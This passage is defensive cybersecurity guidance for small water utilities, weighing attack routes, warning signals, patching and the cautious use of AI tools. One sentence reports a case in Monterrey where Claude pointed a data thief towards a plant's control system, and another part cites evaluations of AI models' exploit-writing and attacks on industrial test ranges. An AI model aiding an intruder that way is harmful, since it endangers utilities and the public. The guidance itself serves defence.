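Route A's expected loss today is 7.5 times route B's, so skilled attempts would have to grow more than 7.5 times as much as unskilled ones for B to become more urgent. If AI multiplied both by five, or by 25, A would stay more urgent. A rise in route B's chance of success from 10 to 75 per cent would make the two equally urgent, even with no increase in attempts. Only news that affects one route much more than the other can therefore change the order.

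Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns route A. For example, NSA's warning about AI-written scripts describes attackers who look for exposed or poorly protected controllers. The Monterrey case is closer to route B, because Claude pointed a data thief towards the control system. Nobody has measured how much AI has increased either kind of attempt, and a 25-fold increase would be very large.

Even if the order of urgency reverses, the utility may still do the same job first, because the jobs take different amounts of time. Suppose one technician does both jobs and the utility faces the third danger, with an expected loss of $30,000 a year on route A and $100,000 a year on route B. The table shows the total expected loss on each route until its repair is finished.

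| Time needed | Total if A comes first | Total if B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 day, B takes 60 days | $16,800 | $21,500 |
| Both take 60 days | $37,800 | $26,300 |

A one-day job should come first even when it is the less urgent of the two. The reversal matters when closing route A is also slow, perhaps because the contractor has to build private connections to dozens of stations. It also affects budgeting, since a utility that can afford only one large project next year should then choose segmentation.

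### News that should change the plan

A utility can decide in advance which events would reopen its plan, much as ASD's ACSC recommends for isolation. These seem the most useful.

| Signal | What it changes | Work to bring forward |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory names a controller or remote-access product that the utility uses | Attempts against that product | Check and protect it the same day |
| Attackers break into another customer of the same contractor | They may have the contractor's logins | Replace those logins and check controller programs |
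| An open-weight model finishes an industrial range | Many more people could try route B | Segmentation, remote access and monitoring |
| Any model finishes an industrial range that has active defenders | Monitoring may stop fewer attacks | Physical limits and manual operation |
| Ordinary criminals deliberately damage a plant that had no exposed devices | Route B attacks have spread beyond a few specialists | All remaining work on route B |
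| The utility adds a modem, contractor or cloud service | There may be a new way in | Repeat the first week's checks |

The last of these has nothing to do with AI, and for most utilities it will probably happen more often than the others.

The open-weight signal could come soon. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months applied to Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview finished in May, an open model would finish it between September and December 2026. The lag may well be longer for a large jump in ability, but a utility that waits for this signal before it begins segmentation could start too late.

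An open model that writes much better exploits would be a similar signal. In tests published by NIST, the US standards institute, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on exploit development, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. An operator could conclude little from a rise from 32 to 40 per cent, but an open model that succeeded in 20 tasks would mean that people could take over software in this way without a developer monitoring them.

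Other announcements shouldn't change the order of work:

- **A developer says that a model has crossed a threshold.** The label says nothing about the utility's own equipment, and attackers may not have the model.
- **Models improve faster on general tests.** In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI says this doesn't show how the ability would carry over to defended, real-world systems.
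- **A search finds thousands more flaws.** This matters to the utility when one of them is in a product it uses.
- **An agency repeats advice that the utility has already followed.**

Such news can still be a reason to keep to the deadlines. Product launches are also a poor signal, because a later version of the same model can be much more capable, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

A small utility needs its sector's information service to follow all this for it. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) passed the Siemens warning to water utilities the day after the agencies issued it. One named person at the utility, with a deputy for holidays, should receive these messages. The information services could also help by marking which warnings require new work.

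### What not to do in a hurry

NSA says to test every update away from the live plant first, and to install critical patches as soon as possible. Urgent warnings tempt people to skip the test when patching controllers. CISA recommends patching during planned downtime, with a possible exception for flaws that attackers are known to be using. It also recommends assessing the effects of any defensive measure before applying it, which covers firewall rules as well as patches.

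Some invented figures illustrate when an exception is worth making. Suppose an untested patch has a one in 20 chance of stopping the plant, which would cost $100,000. Installing it then has an expected cost of $5,000. If the controller is behind a firewall and the flaw adds $100 of expected harm a week, waiting 26 weeks for the next outage costs $2,600, so waiting is better. If the controller has to stay exposed and the flaw adds $2,000 a week, waiting costs more than installing the untested patch after two and a half weeks. Usually, it is better still for engineers to spend a few days testing the patch on a spare, then arrange a short outage with staff ready to run the process by hand.

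Repeated alarms can wear staff out. Siemens lists four official warnings relevant to its customers between June 2025 and August 2026, counting one update. Each was justified and more specific than the last. But the main measures Siemens recommends are few and familiar: update devices, take them off unsafe networks or shield them, and use strong passwords. Engineers who gave up a weekend for each of the first three warnings may not read the fourth carefully.

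A one-page record would reduce this burden. It would list each measure, the date someone finished it, and who checked it. When a warning arrives, the named person compares it with the record. If the warning names no new device, weakness or measure, that person only has to confirm that the protection still works, which might take 15 minutes. If the record shows an unfinished job, they should tell the manager that this job is late, because another general message about AI is unlikely to get it done.

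### Using AI for defence

A large utility with its own security team can use AI tools now. A small one should finish the first week's work before considering them, and should probably wait until the two-month work is well under way. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with several allied agencies in December 2025, advises owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. For example, comparing controller programs each week needs only ordinary software.

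The best early uses of AI are in the office, where a mistake is less likely to stop the plant. A model can sort patches by the products the utility owns, look for contradictions in firewall rules, or search logs for signs of an intruder. Amazon Web Services says AI cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes, according to Power Magazine. Amazon is a supplier and one of the world's largest computing companies, so a utility should expect a smaller saving.

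False alarms can cancel the benefit of a detection tool. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes, and want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a tool examines 20,000 network events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. That is 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If the plant has one real intrusion a year, almost no one on staff will still be reading the alarms carefully when it happens. At one false alarm per million events, there would be about seven a year, and staff could investigate each one properly. A utility should run a trial on its own traffic and count the alarms before it pays for a tool.

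The agencies want a person to approve important actions in the control system, and an automatic or manual way to keep operating if the AI fails. They say that large language models, the kind behind Claude and ChatGPT, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. Newer models may be more reliable than those the agencies had in mind, but operators still can't easily find out how often a model would be wrong about their own plant.

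The person who checks the AI's output should be the one who would approve the same change from a human contractor. If a model reports a wrong alarm limit in the water plant's PLC, a control engineer who knows the process compares the limit with the design documents and tests the correction on a spare PLC. A security analyst can check findings about office computers. A small utility may have to use its contractor's engineer for both kinds of check, and the contract should then name who is responsible. The checker should compare readings with another source, such as a hand-held meter, because the same model may repeat its mistake if asked again.

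The utility also has to decide what data an outside AI service may receive. The agencies' guidance doesn't set a rule for each kind of data, but it supports a division like this one.

| Data | May it leave the site? |
|---|---|
| Supplier manuals, public warnings and patch notes | Yes |
| Office and remote-access logs | Yes, under contract and after someone removes passwords and personal details |
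| Process readings, such as flow and pressure | Only what the task needs, preferably as summaries |
| Controller programs, network diagrams, alarm limits and safety documents | Normally no |

The agencies single out the last group because it stays useful to attackers for years. Process readings usually lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain their patterns for much longer. The plant should send readings out through a one-way or tightly controlled connection, because an AI service with permanent access to the control network would give attackers another way in.

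This is a problem because some of the most useful work, such as checking a controller program for hidden changes, needs the data in the last row. One option is to run an open-weight model on a computer at the site with no internet connection. It will be less capable than the best commercial models, but no data leaves the plant. Another is to use a supplier that already holds the programs and accepts written limits on where it stores them, who sees them and whether anyone may train a model on them.

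Contractors may already be sending this data out. An integrator that keeps copies of a utility's controller programs could paste one into a commercial AI service to save time, without the utility knowing. The utility can ask about this in the first week's call, when it asks about remote access.
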